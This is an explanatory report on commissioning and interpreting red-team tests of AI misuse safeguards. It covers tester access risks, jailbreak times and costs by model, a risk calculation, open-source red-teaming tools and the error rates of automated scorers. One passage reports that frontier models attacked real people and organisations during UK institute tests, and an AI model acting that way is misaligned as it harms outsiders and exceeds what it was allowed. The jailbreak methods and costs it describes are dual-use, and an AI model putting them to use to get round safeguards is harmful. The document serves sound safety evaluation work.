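Almost everything that helps a tester would also help an attacker who got hold of it. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked notes on a classifier's weaknesses could help people bypass it, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to assist a cyberattack. Testers who see the probabilities a model assigns to possible words may be able to work out details of its design.

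Developers "frequently" give CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments. Most private testers probably don't have comparable access.

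Giving outsiders access to AI models has led to leaks and unauthorized use before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced the model's limited release. The group reportedly used the credentials of a forum member who worked for one of Anthropic's outside contractors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment. Neither case is known to have involved a safeguard test, but a red team's accounts and files could leak in the same ways.

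The RUSI framework is meant to help developers match precautions to the access they grant. Hurel and colleagues developed it from three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total. They divide access into seven types, including querying the model, reading its internals, changing its internals, and seeing evaluation data. For each type, they rate the danger of theft, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and other problems as low, medium or high. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access.

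The framework assigns the greatest overall risk to letting outsiders change a model's internals, because someone could remove its safety features or plant hidden behaviour. It assigns the lowest overall risk to querying the model and seeing evaluation results, but still rates ordinary querying as high-risk for jailbreaks and evaluation results as high-risk for accidental exposure. A safeguard red team needs to query the model and produces evaluation results of its own, so in a typical test, protecting the team's findings may deserve as much attention as protecting the model.

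Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and some of the threats behind them are still hypothetical. The framework covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. Its recommended controls are mostly familiar from computer security:

- Developers should give testers only the access their task requires, through accounts that expire automatically and need more than a password.
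- For the most sensitive access, developers should use secure environments from which testers cannot export the model.
- Both sides should keep and review logs, agree in advance how to report breaches and dangerous findings, and check for accounts that remain open after the work ends.
- Developers should assess the testers' own security before granting access.

Since the summer of 2026, testing environments have had to contain the model as well as keep thieves out. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK institute. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at three developers were linked to one outside testing firm.

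In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside testing partners for higher-risk evaluations because it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. For its own work on such models, OpenAI was introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and more monitoring. It also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

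In its announcement, OpenAI did not list the controls it would recommend to outside testers or say whether they had to adopt them. A commissioner who wants particular controls should write them into the contract and settle who pays, because a small non-profit may not be able to afford its own isolated testing environment.

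## Comparing the team's resources with a real attacker's

To estimate from a test how long a real attacker would need, the commissioner has to compare the testers' resources with the attacker's. The test makes the safeguards look weaker than that attacker would find them if the testers had more resources, and stronger if they had fewer.

### Who the attackers are

Known attackers range from individuals to governments. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's technical report on its ranking of safeguards, cites lone actors who used AI models to plan mass shootings and bombings, terrorists who used them in combat and daily operations, and states that used them for cyberattacks. Its sources cover the soldier who blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas, the terrorist group Boko Haram, and a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The claim about mass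 shootings comes from allegations in a Florida lawsuit.

The list includes only attackers who were caught or studied, so it probably leaves out the most careful ones. It also doesn't show how much time or money those listed spent getting past safeguards. Anyone commissioning a red team therefore has to estimate most of an attacker's resources.

Developers' own attacker profiles vary almost as much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of models released that July. The worst cyberattacks OpenAI plans for are an intrusion into industrial control systems, an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. It expects mid-tier states, cyberterrorists or organised criminals to carry these out. But OpenAI also wants to stop "moderately skilled, low-resourced individuals and small groups" that attack many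 poorly defended targets at once. Five specialists working for a month might be a fair stand-in for one of these small groups, but not for a state.

### Skill, people and time

Professional testers are usually much better at jailbreaking than a lone criminal, so their results make safeguards look weaker than that criminal would find them. The difference is smaller when a jailbreak is already public. In one test described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), an expert needed only ten minutes to get past the safeguards because a publicly known weakness still worked. A beginner who found the same technique might have been nearly as fast. A state's hackers may be at least as skilled as the testers, in which case the testers have no advantage to correct for.

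Testers' skill in the harmful subject can bias a test in either direction. An attacker who knows most of what an attack requires needs only a little missing information from the model. Testers who know less may not realise which information matters, so their failure makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

Testers often have an advantage over novice attackers because they find out whether an answer is right. A real novice who acts on a wrong answer loses time, as Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the full paper behind the method that the AI Security Institute outlined in May 2025. In their example, testers can submit answers for grading every five minutes with no penalty for mistakes. Clymer and colleagues accept this unrealistic help because they would rather overstate the risk than understate it.

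A test team has more people than a lone attacker but far fewer than the public. Once a product is released, thousands of people can look for jailbreaks, and one of them may post a method that others can copy. Safeguards may therefore be weaker than they look when a small team finds nothing. Clymer and colleagues recommend that, after release, testers be allowed to search social media for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as an attacker could.

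Testers usually have less calendar time too, which again makes safeguards look stronger. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting days instead of weeks with a model before release. The four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 had more than a month, but an attacker can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale. A total of expert hours can hide this difference. Twenty people working two hours each and one person working for a week both record 40 hours, but only the person working for a week has time to develop a difficult idea.

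### Money, inside knowledge, bans and other models

Developers can outspend most attackers. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU in an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that would cost over $700,000, more than 20 times the maximum budget that Clymer and colleagues give a lone novice. The best jailbreak from this search hardly reduced the model's abilities. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and the ordinary model solved 83.6%. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI added protections.

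Outside testers often have far fewer resources. According to Axios, researchers frequently share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage cap. A criminal who pays for several ordinary accounts might be able to send more requests. A large in-house search can therefore underestimate how well safeguards would hold up against a typical criminal, while an external test with a tight usage cap can overestimate it.

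Inside knowledge makes safeguards look weaker, so developers can give it to a team to offset the team's other shortages, as NIST's draft guidance suggests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes the same point and adds that the team could attack a version with looser settings. But there is no agreed way to compare such advantages with an attacker's extra effort, so seeing the classifier's scores could make up for more or less than a month of an attacker's time.

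Exempting testers from account bans has the same effect. Clymer and colleagues suggest correcting for this with a second test. In the main test, testers are told when they would have been banned but can continue, and the developer adds time to their score for each ban. In the second test, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the company's identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot try. If a new account takes two days to obtain and a tester would have lost five accounts, the developer would add ten days to the time the tester spent.

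Finally, attackers can switch to another model, while a team hired to test one product can't. The team's result may be accurate for that product but still overstate how well the public is protected. In 2026 UK AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking skills similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusal training cheaply and run it without a monitor, and the developer can't patch those copies.

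Strong safeguards on the best models are still useful because an attacker who switches to another model usually gets a weaker one. UK AISI calls the resulting delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare for a capability before it becomes cheap and widely available. But the newest model's safeguards give little protection against a task that an older model can already do.

When a team has more of one resource than a real attacker but less of another, the two differences do not necessarily cancel out. Nobody knows, for example, whether twice the skill makes up for half the time. Testers should therefore report each resource separately, so that readers with a different attacker in mind can make their own adjustments.

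### How long experts need

Since teams differ so much, changes in effort over time are easiest to interpret when the same team does all the testing. The UK institute has published such a comparison for two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model. The second took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. By then it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so the improvement was in how much effort a jailbreak required.

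The 40-fold rise comes from only two models in one of the best-defended subjects. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. He attributed most of the progress to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to improvements in the models' intelligence. In the competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

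Newer figures are also measured in hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in about six hours. OpenAI says the institute often developed universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 "within hours". These results do not continue the earlier trend, because they concern hacking rather than biology, and the GPT-5.6 testers had inside knowledge.

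Davies says his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, so six hours of its work may indicate stronger safeguards in 2026 than in 2024. He calls time "a pretty rough metric", perhaps partly for this reason. The time spent on a test can also leave out a lot of earlier work. In another test, The Star reported, the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts. An attacker without that software would have to build it first.

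### From hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could use hours like these to estimate risk. Their paper is an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set limit. It covers novices with less than $30,000 and little experience in the harmful subject who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The calculation has five steps:

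1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the help an attacker would need.
2. Red-team members try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after each hour of work. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
3. The developer adds time for safeguards it tested separately, such as bans, and combines the testers' records into one curve. The curve gives the time E(r) that an attacker would lose to the safeguards while getting r requests answered.
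4. Experts estimate how many people attempt the attack each year, how long they are willing to keep trying, and how their chance of success grows with time. They do this for a world without the AI assistant and for one in which it has no safeguards.
5. The developer delays the attacker's progress by the time lost to the safeguards, then calculates how many people would still persist long enough to succeed.

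The fifth step rests on a simple equation. Suppose that an attacker with an unprotected model makes Q requests a day. After r requests, r/Q days have passed, and the chance of success is p_pre(r/Q). With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same point later, so that

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Subtracting the risk without any assistant gives the "uplift", the part for which the assistant is responsible. (In the paper's printed equation for the risk without an assistant, p_pre appears where the definitions call for the no-assistant curve.)

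The example below takes some of its numbers from Clymer and colleagues. In their paper, a novice benefits from at most three answered requests a day, and the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. They leave it to experts to estimate how many attackers there are and how likely those attackers are to succeed, so the figures used here for those are invented.

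Suppose 100 novices begin an attempt each year. The project takes eight weeks of daily work and 168 requests with an unprotected assistant, or 30 weeks without an assistant. Forty of the novices would persist for eight weeks, 10 for 15 weeks and 2 for 30 weeks. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. The example also assumes that getting past the safeguards takes seven hours, the time the UK institute's expert needed. This is cautious because a novice would probably be slower.

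| Situation | Time needed | Novices who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 weeks | 2 | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 8 weeks | 40 | 4 |
| Jailbreak found once, then reused | 8 weeks and 1 day | About 40 | About 4 |
| New jailbreak needed every day | 15 weeks | 10 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the developer blocks each jailbreak within a day. The attacker then has to find 56 of them, one for each day's requests, which takes 392 hours, or seven weeks of eight-hour days. The uplift falls from 3.8 successful attacks a year to 0.8. If the developer had set its limit at one extra attack a year, the assistant would pass.

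In the third row, the seven hours make almost no difference because the attacker spends them only once. On these numbers, a 40-fold rise from ten minutes to seven hours would barely reduce the risk unless the developer also found and blocked jailbreaks quickly. If a novice needed 50 times as long as the expert, however, finding a single jailbreak would take 350 hours, or more than six weeks. The result therefore depends heavily on how much longer a novice takes than an expert, and the UK institute says only "far longer".

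Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They concede that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that err towards caution. The weakest assumption is probably that each attempt is independent of the others. Attackers share jailbreaks, and the expert who needed ten minutes was using a public one, so a single post could cut the time all 100 novices lose to safeguards.

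The safety case includes a partial answer. The developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak and found that, with their example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit, so the developer would have time to react. However, the simulation assumes that a public jailbreak does not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. The method also suits slow projects much better than attacks that need only a few answers, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. A criminal who could get working attack code in an afternoon would finish well before the developer's one-month deadline.

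Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It may be most useful for showing which missing number matters most. In the example above, the result depends heavily on how many people would persist for 15 weeks instead of eight, which no red team can measure.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, measures effort in dollars. The researchers attacked four models through the same kind of API access that paying developers use. They wrote 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. They tried 1,500 attacks, each a combination of known techniques. Software chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

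FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one or more of the five subjects. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, again requiring success on at least half, before running the full set of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
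|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 if one exists |

The results also give a rare measure of how much jailbreaking skill helps. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. A lone criminal without that skill could still succeed on either model by trying enough combinations, if someone else had built the software.

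The weaknesses were uneven across subjects. The technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and it counts a jailbreak even if it works in only one subject. It therefore does not support FAR.AI's claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested".

The dollar figures also depend on how costs are calculated. For hacking requests to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI divides its total spending by the number of jailbreaks it found, which gives an average of $24 each. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of finding and confirming a first jailbreak. They multiply the price of an attempt by the number of attempts needed to test each attack, and by the number of attacks an attacker would try before succeeding.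 They also correct for attacks that are nearly the same, since variants of one idea are not separate weaknesses.

By this measure, finding the same weakness in Grok 4.5 costs $206. An attacker who skips the cheap first screening and tests every attack on 103 requests would pay $954. A criminal with $1,000 could afford any of the three prices ($24, $206 or $954), and the models rank the same under all the settings FAR.AI tried. However, the $24 figure is comparable with a price from another study only if both use the same definition.

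The $14,000 figure for the strongest models is a statistical bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar attacks would work. FAR.AI converts that rate into a minimum expected cost of a jailbreak. The bound is the same, $14,200, for every model and subject where no attack worked, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also doesn't rule out a jailbreak by the novice in the safety case, who may have almost $30,000.

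The costs cover model usage but not the labour of building the software or replacing banned accounts, so they could be much too low for an attacker who starts from nothing. They could also be too high for an attacker with a better method, because FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. These tend to work better against the most robust models but cost more to run. The tests covered chat answers, not long tasks a model carries out as an agent. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

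FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds reliably produces usable help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several leading developers already use. It says that a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art protection, but that a pass doesn't show the model is secure. A government could reasonably use such a standard to avoid buying the weakest products, but it would need a harder test for a model that could help a well-funded attacker.

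### Two different results for GPT-5.6

The UK institute's results on GPT-5.6 were much less reassuring than FAR.AI's. According to OpenAI, the institute attacked the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response to its findings. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round before launch. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, apparently without weakening its abilities.

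Serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of steps, and OpenAI's defence relies on attackers needing a new jailbreak at each one. The institute's jailbreaks removed that need. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after the launch on 9 July, and found no universal jailbreak in hacking or any other subject. Fixes that OpenAI had made by then may explain some of the difference from the institute's results, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, given what the institute expected. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in the previous model, GPT-5.5, although the institute had got past its hacking safeguards in about six hours.

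FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks and did not adapt them to the model's answers. The institute's experts again had inside access, including live classifier labels, so they could learn from each failure. They also tested long agentic tasks, while FAR.AI tested chat answers. A model can resist every attack on a fixed list and still fail against a skilled team that changes its methods.

FAR.AI's result better represents a lone criminal who relies on public techniques, and it is good news about GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's result better represents a state's hackers, though the testers' inside knowledge probably made their work faster. Neither test measured how long a skilled team would need with ordinary accounts and no inside knowledge, which would matter most for judging the risk from organised criminals. Tests by the four private organisations cannot show this either, because OpenAI gave them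 similar inside access.

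## Open-source tools and automated scoring

FAR.AI could try 1,500 attacks on each of four models because software automated much of the work. Testers who cannot build such software can start from free tools that companies, academics and the UK's AI Security Institute have released. These tools send far more requests than a person could type. Most also judge the answers, though less reliably than they send requests. If a scan reports 30 bypasses, the commissioner needs to know how many a knowledgeable person would accept as real.

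### The parts most tools share

Most tools have the same five parts, though their makers use different names for them. The first is a set of test requests, and the second varies those requests, for instance by rewording or translating them. A connection sends the requests to the system under test, which may be a bare model or a finished app. A scorer judges the answers, and a log records the run. In NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, for example, the test requests come from "probes", the varying components are "buffs", the connections are "generators" and the scorers are "detectors".

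The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* uses a harmless test case to show how the tool's parts work together. Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where there is a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to work out where Hannah will look for it.

Inspect stores this question in a dataset with the right answer, "pantry". It prompts the model to reason step by step, collects the answer, and then prompts the model to criticise its own work. A scorer compares the final answer with the stored one, and Inspect saves the exchange and the score in a log. A tester could add reworded copies of the question to check whether wording matters.

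A keyword search can't reliably score even this easy question. A search for "pantry" would accept the wrong answer "Hannah will look in the bucket, because she doesn't know about the pantry". The example therefore uses a model to grade the whole answer.

A safeguard test replaces the puzzle with a forbidden request, and the right answer with a description of harmful help. Scoring is harder because thousands of different answers could be harmful, and many more could look harmful but be of no use.

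Some tools also use the scores to decide what to do next. Microsoft's PyRIT can hold a long conversation with a model, revising each request based on the last answer, and end it as soon as the scorer reports success. If the scorer reports success wrongly, the tool records a bypass that never happened and stops looking for a real one.

### Seven tools and benchmarks

PyRIT grew out of scripts that Microsoft's red team wrote in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *PyRIT*. Microsoft released it in 2024. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page now describes a command-line scanner, a browser interface for manual testing, and a framework for building custom tests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has tried out PyRIT in detail.

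NVIDIA's garak is closer to a conventional security scanner. It has more than 190 probes, many of them for problems other than misuse, such as made-up facts and leaked training data. By default it collects five answers to each prompt, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), published on Red Hat's developer site, shows readers how to scan an open-weight model on their own hardware. Red Hat sells AI products that it developed with NVIDIA.

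Inspect is a general framework for evaluating models and comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute calls it a toolkit for measuring capabilities, though the same parts can run a safeguard test. Inspect also has the clearest record of use by an outside tester. The institute uses it to run many of its own evaluations of frontier models, according to its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

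Promptfoo began in 2024 as a tool for companies that build applications on other firms' models. Webster and D'Angelo report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool had a following of more than 350,000 developers, 130,000 of whom used it each month.

The other three are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a standard way to score the answers. Researchers led by the Center for AI Safety published HarmBench in 2024 so that academics could compare attacks and defences on the same harmful requests. Academics at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere released StrongREJECT the same year because many jailbreaks that earlier papers had counted as successes produced useless answers. Its scorer gives refusals zero and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are.

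The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, measures a model's safety on harmful requests with and without a standard set of jailbreak attacks, and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that the safety scores of 39 text models fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points under attack, and that 35 of the models received a lower grade.

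| Tool | Maker and owner | Licence | Main purpose | State in late 2026 | Documented use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | Automated and hand-run attacks on models and apps | Version 1.2.1 | Cloud Security Alliance trial |
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | Scanning for many known weaknesses | Version 0.18.0 | Red Hat tutorial |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | Building and running evaluations | Version 0.3.271 came out in September; still in beta | The institute's own evaluations of developers' models |
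| promptfoo | OpenAI, since 2026 | MIT | Testing applications during development | Still open source | Anthropic, itself a developer |
| HarmBench | Academics and the Center for AI Safety | MIT | Comparing attacks and defences | Public benchmark from 2024 | RAND study of automated graders |
| StrongREJECT | Academics | MIT | Scoring how useful a jailbroken answer is | Public benchmark from 2024 | Academic papers on jailbreaks |
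| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | MLCommons | Not given in the announcement | Measuring the loss of safety under attack | Version 0.5 published; 1.0 planned for early 2026 | MLCommons' tests of 39 text models |

The last column contains little evidence. A tutorial and a trial of the tool itself show that outsiders can run PyRIT and garak, but neither is an independent test of a developer's safeguards. Outside testers rarely name their software in published red-team reports. Whoever commissions a test should ask for the name and version, so that readers can look up a public tool's known faults.

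### What OpenAI's purchase of promptfoo changes

OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. The deal has since closed, and the project's code repository now describes it as "now part of OpenAI". Both companies promised to keep the tool open source, and Promptfoo's founders said it would continue to support models from many companies.

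An outside team that tests an OpenAI model with promptfoo is now using a tool that OpenAI owns. This need not bias the result, since anyone can read the code and the licence lets outsiders continue with their own copy if OpenAI neglects the project. But OpenAI's staff can decide which attacks to add and which scorer the tool uses by default. They could favour OpenAI's products without hiding anything, by being slow to add an attack that works on those products.

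Testers can protect themselves with fairly little effort by fixing the version before the test, adding their own attacks and checking the scorer against human-graded answers. They should also find out what data leaves their computers. Promptfoo's maintainers say evaluations run locally, but testers should confirm that this applies to every step of a red-team run, including writing the test requests.

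OpenAI also sells a managed service, which is less suitable for independent work. According to OpenAI's *Red teaming* page, customers may submit only assets that they own or have express permission to test. They also need OpenAI's written permission to look for weaknesses in third-party code. A researcher therefore could not rely on the service to examine another company's product without being asked.

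The other owners have commercial interests too. Microsoft has built PyRIT into a red-teaming agent on Foundry, its own AI platform (Microsoft, 2025). NVIDIA sells the hardware that many AI companies depend on. Inspect belongs to a government institute that has no model to sell but does need developers' cooperation. An outside team can depend less on any one owner by running tools from two owners and reporting where the results differ.

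### What scanners find and what they miss

Scanners are good at repeating a test exactly. After a developer changes a classifier, a scanner can resend the same requests and show which ones now get through. A person repeating the test by hand would tire, vary the wording and forget some cases. Scanners can also run every time a developer updates a product, so testers may find a returning weakness within hours.

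Open-source tools keep good records. According to garak's *FAQ*, the report from each run contains the model's settings, every prompt, every answer and the score each answer received. An auditor can use the report to check the scores instead of relying on a summary.

In the same FAQ, garak's developers answer "No" to the question of whether its results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better than a lower one on the same probe, but scores from different probes have no common scale. To give the scores context, garak compares them with those of a reference group of models. The developers prefer open-weight models for this group because they are easier to survey. A good score may therefore only show that a product is harder to break than models with few protections. Updates to the group also make scores harder to compare over time.

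Scanners mostly find weaknesses that are already known. Some tools adapt their requests during a run, but a person still has to supply the general approach. For example, FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, although the UK institute's experts, who had inside access, had found some before launch.

Public test requests also become less useful over time, since developers can train their models to refuse them. A model might then do well on HarmBench and badly on new requests of the same kind. Gray Swan keeps the items in its benchmarks private for this reason, so outsiders have to trust its description of what it tested.

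Long agent tasks are another gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with the security group OWASP AI Exchange, found that PyRIT tests how a model responds to malicious prompts but does not run real agents. For example, a tester can tell the model that it has an administrator's rights, but PyRIT doesn't create an account with those rights or check whether the system enforces its limits. The paper also found PyRIT weak at tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long periods. Inspect is better suited because it can give a model tools and run the model's code in an isolated environment, but the tester still has to build a realistic task.

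Scanners can test a whole product if the tester connects them to it. PyRIT can operate a web browser, so it can use a chat app as a customer would. In *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a Talk Python interview, the guest recommended testing through the app because testers who connect directly to the model may reach the wrong version or miss faults in the surrounding software. Many scans still connect directly because it is quicker, so their results don't cover safeguards that exist only in the app.

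### How often scorers disagree with people

PyRIT's earliest scorers looked for particular words, such as "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. Song (2026), in *Scoring Scorers*, describes how Microsoft's team moved to model judges and found that these wrongly flagged answers that were off topic or only sounded dangerous, and missed harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite language. To measure the problem, the red team and outside specialists spent months producing and grading several hundred pairs of requests and answers.

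Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares its scorers with those human grades. One scorer, which counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, matched the human grades 83% of the time. The published rates imply that it scored 395 answers, 191 of which people had graded as successes. It flagged 183 of those 191, but it also wrongly flagged 58 of the other 204, or 28%. A stricter scorer, which uses a model to judge whether the answer met the user's goal, wrongly flagged only 17 of the 204 but missed 57 of the 191 successes.

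The two scorers have almost the same accuracy, 83% and 81%, but they would lead to very different reports. The lenient one makes safeguards look weaker than they are, while the strict one can make them look stronger because it misses nearly a third of the attacks that succeeded.

Small changes to a scorer can also affect how often it agrees with people. Two of Microsoft's entries list the same type of scorer, the same model and the same randomness setting, but one agreed with people 81% of the time and the other 74%. The most likely cause is a difference in their instructions. Microsoft treats any change to the judge's model, instructions or settings as creating a new scorer that needs its own measurements. A published test should describe its scorer exactly, because "an AI judge graded the answers" could refer to any of these scorers.

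Judges also match human ratings better on some subjects than others. Microsoft tested a scorer that rates harm on a scale from 0 to 1. For violent content, its ratings differed from people's by 0.16 on average, and a standard measure of agreement came to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. For software exploits, the average difference was 0.34 and the agreement only 0.49, which Microsoft classes as weak. This is a concern for tests of safeguards against hacking, where a judge has to distinguish working attack code from code that only looks right. The scorer used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a stronger judge may do better.

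*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, compared five methods of instructing model judges on four sets of answers that experts had already graded, including answers from HarmBench. The simplest method, which gave the judge one clear set of grading rules, worked best. It reduced the average distance from the experts' grades by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with the basic graders. Methods that split the rules into many small criteria, or had software rewrite the instructions, often did worse.

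In several cases, the simple method matched or beat people without expert knowledge, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But those comparisons came from a small pilot on essays and biology questions, not HarmBench. A judge that matches non-experts can also still be wrong about chemistry, because both may miss the same convincing mistake. Dev and colleagues note that, in earlier research, model judges agreed poorly with experts in specialised fields. They advise benchmark developers to check their automated graders against experts before using them.

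Some tools have scorers that nobody has checked. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that its developers have measured only some of their detectors, and that some of the "correct" labels they used came from other models. They rank detectors by F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real successes that the detector catches. An F1 above 0.8 counts as "excellent". PyRIT's lenient scorer reached 0.85, so it would count as excellent even though it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the unsuccessful answers.

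### When most flags are wrong

The lenient scorer got such a high F1 partly because nearly half the answers in Microsoft's test set were real successes. Successes are rare in tests of well-protected models. In Gray Swan's benchmarks, each attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards for chemical misuse and a 2.9% chance for biological misuse. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, the rate ranged from 0.3% for the most robust model to 11.4% for the least robust.

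Suppose a red team collects 1,000 answers, and 10 of them are real bypasses. An automated scorer flags all 10, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20 answers. About two-thirds of the 30 flags are therefore wrong, even though the scorer classified 98% of all the answers correctly.

The problem gets worse as the safeguards improve:

| Real bypasses in 1,000 answers | False flags | Total flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
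|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 118 | 15% |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 95% |

If a developer reduced real bypasses from 10 to 1, the scan's flags would fall only from 30 to 21, making a tenfold improvement look modest.

PyRIT's lenient scorer would do much worse than the one in this example. If it wrongly flagged 28% of the 990 harmless answers, the team would have about 280 false flags to sort through. The real number would probably be lower, because a well-protected model mostly gives plain, easily recognised refusals, while Microsoft's test set included harder cases. The team can only find out by checking the scorer on answers from the model under test.

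A team that knows its scorer's error rates can correct the overall figure. If *q* is the share of answers flagged, *f* the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged and *s* the share of real bypasses caught, the true rate of bypasses is

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

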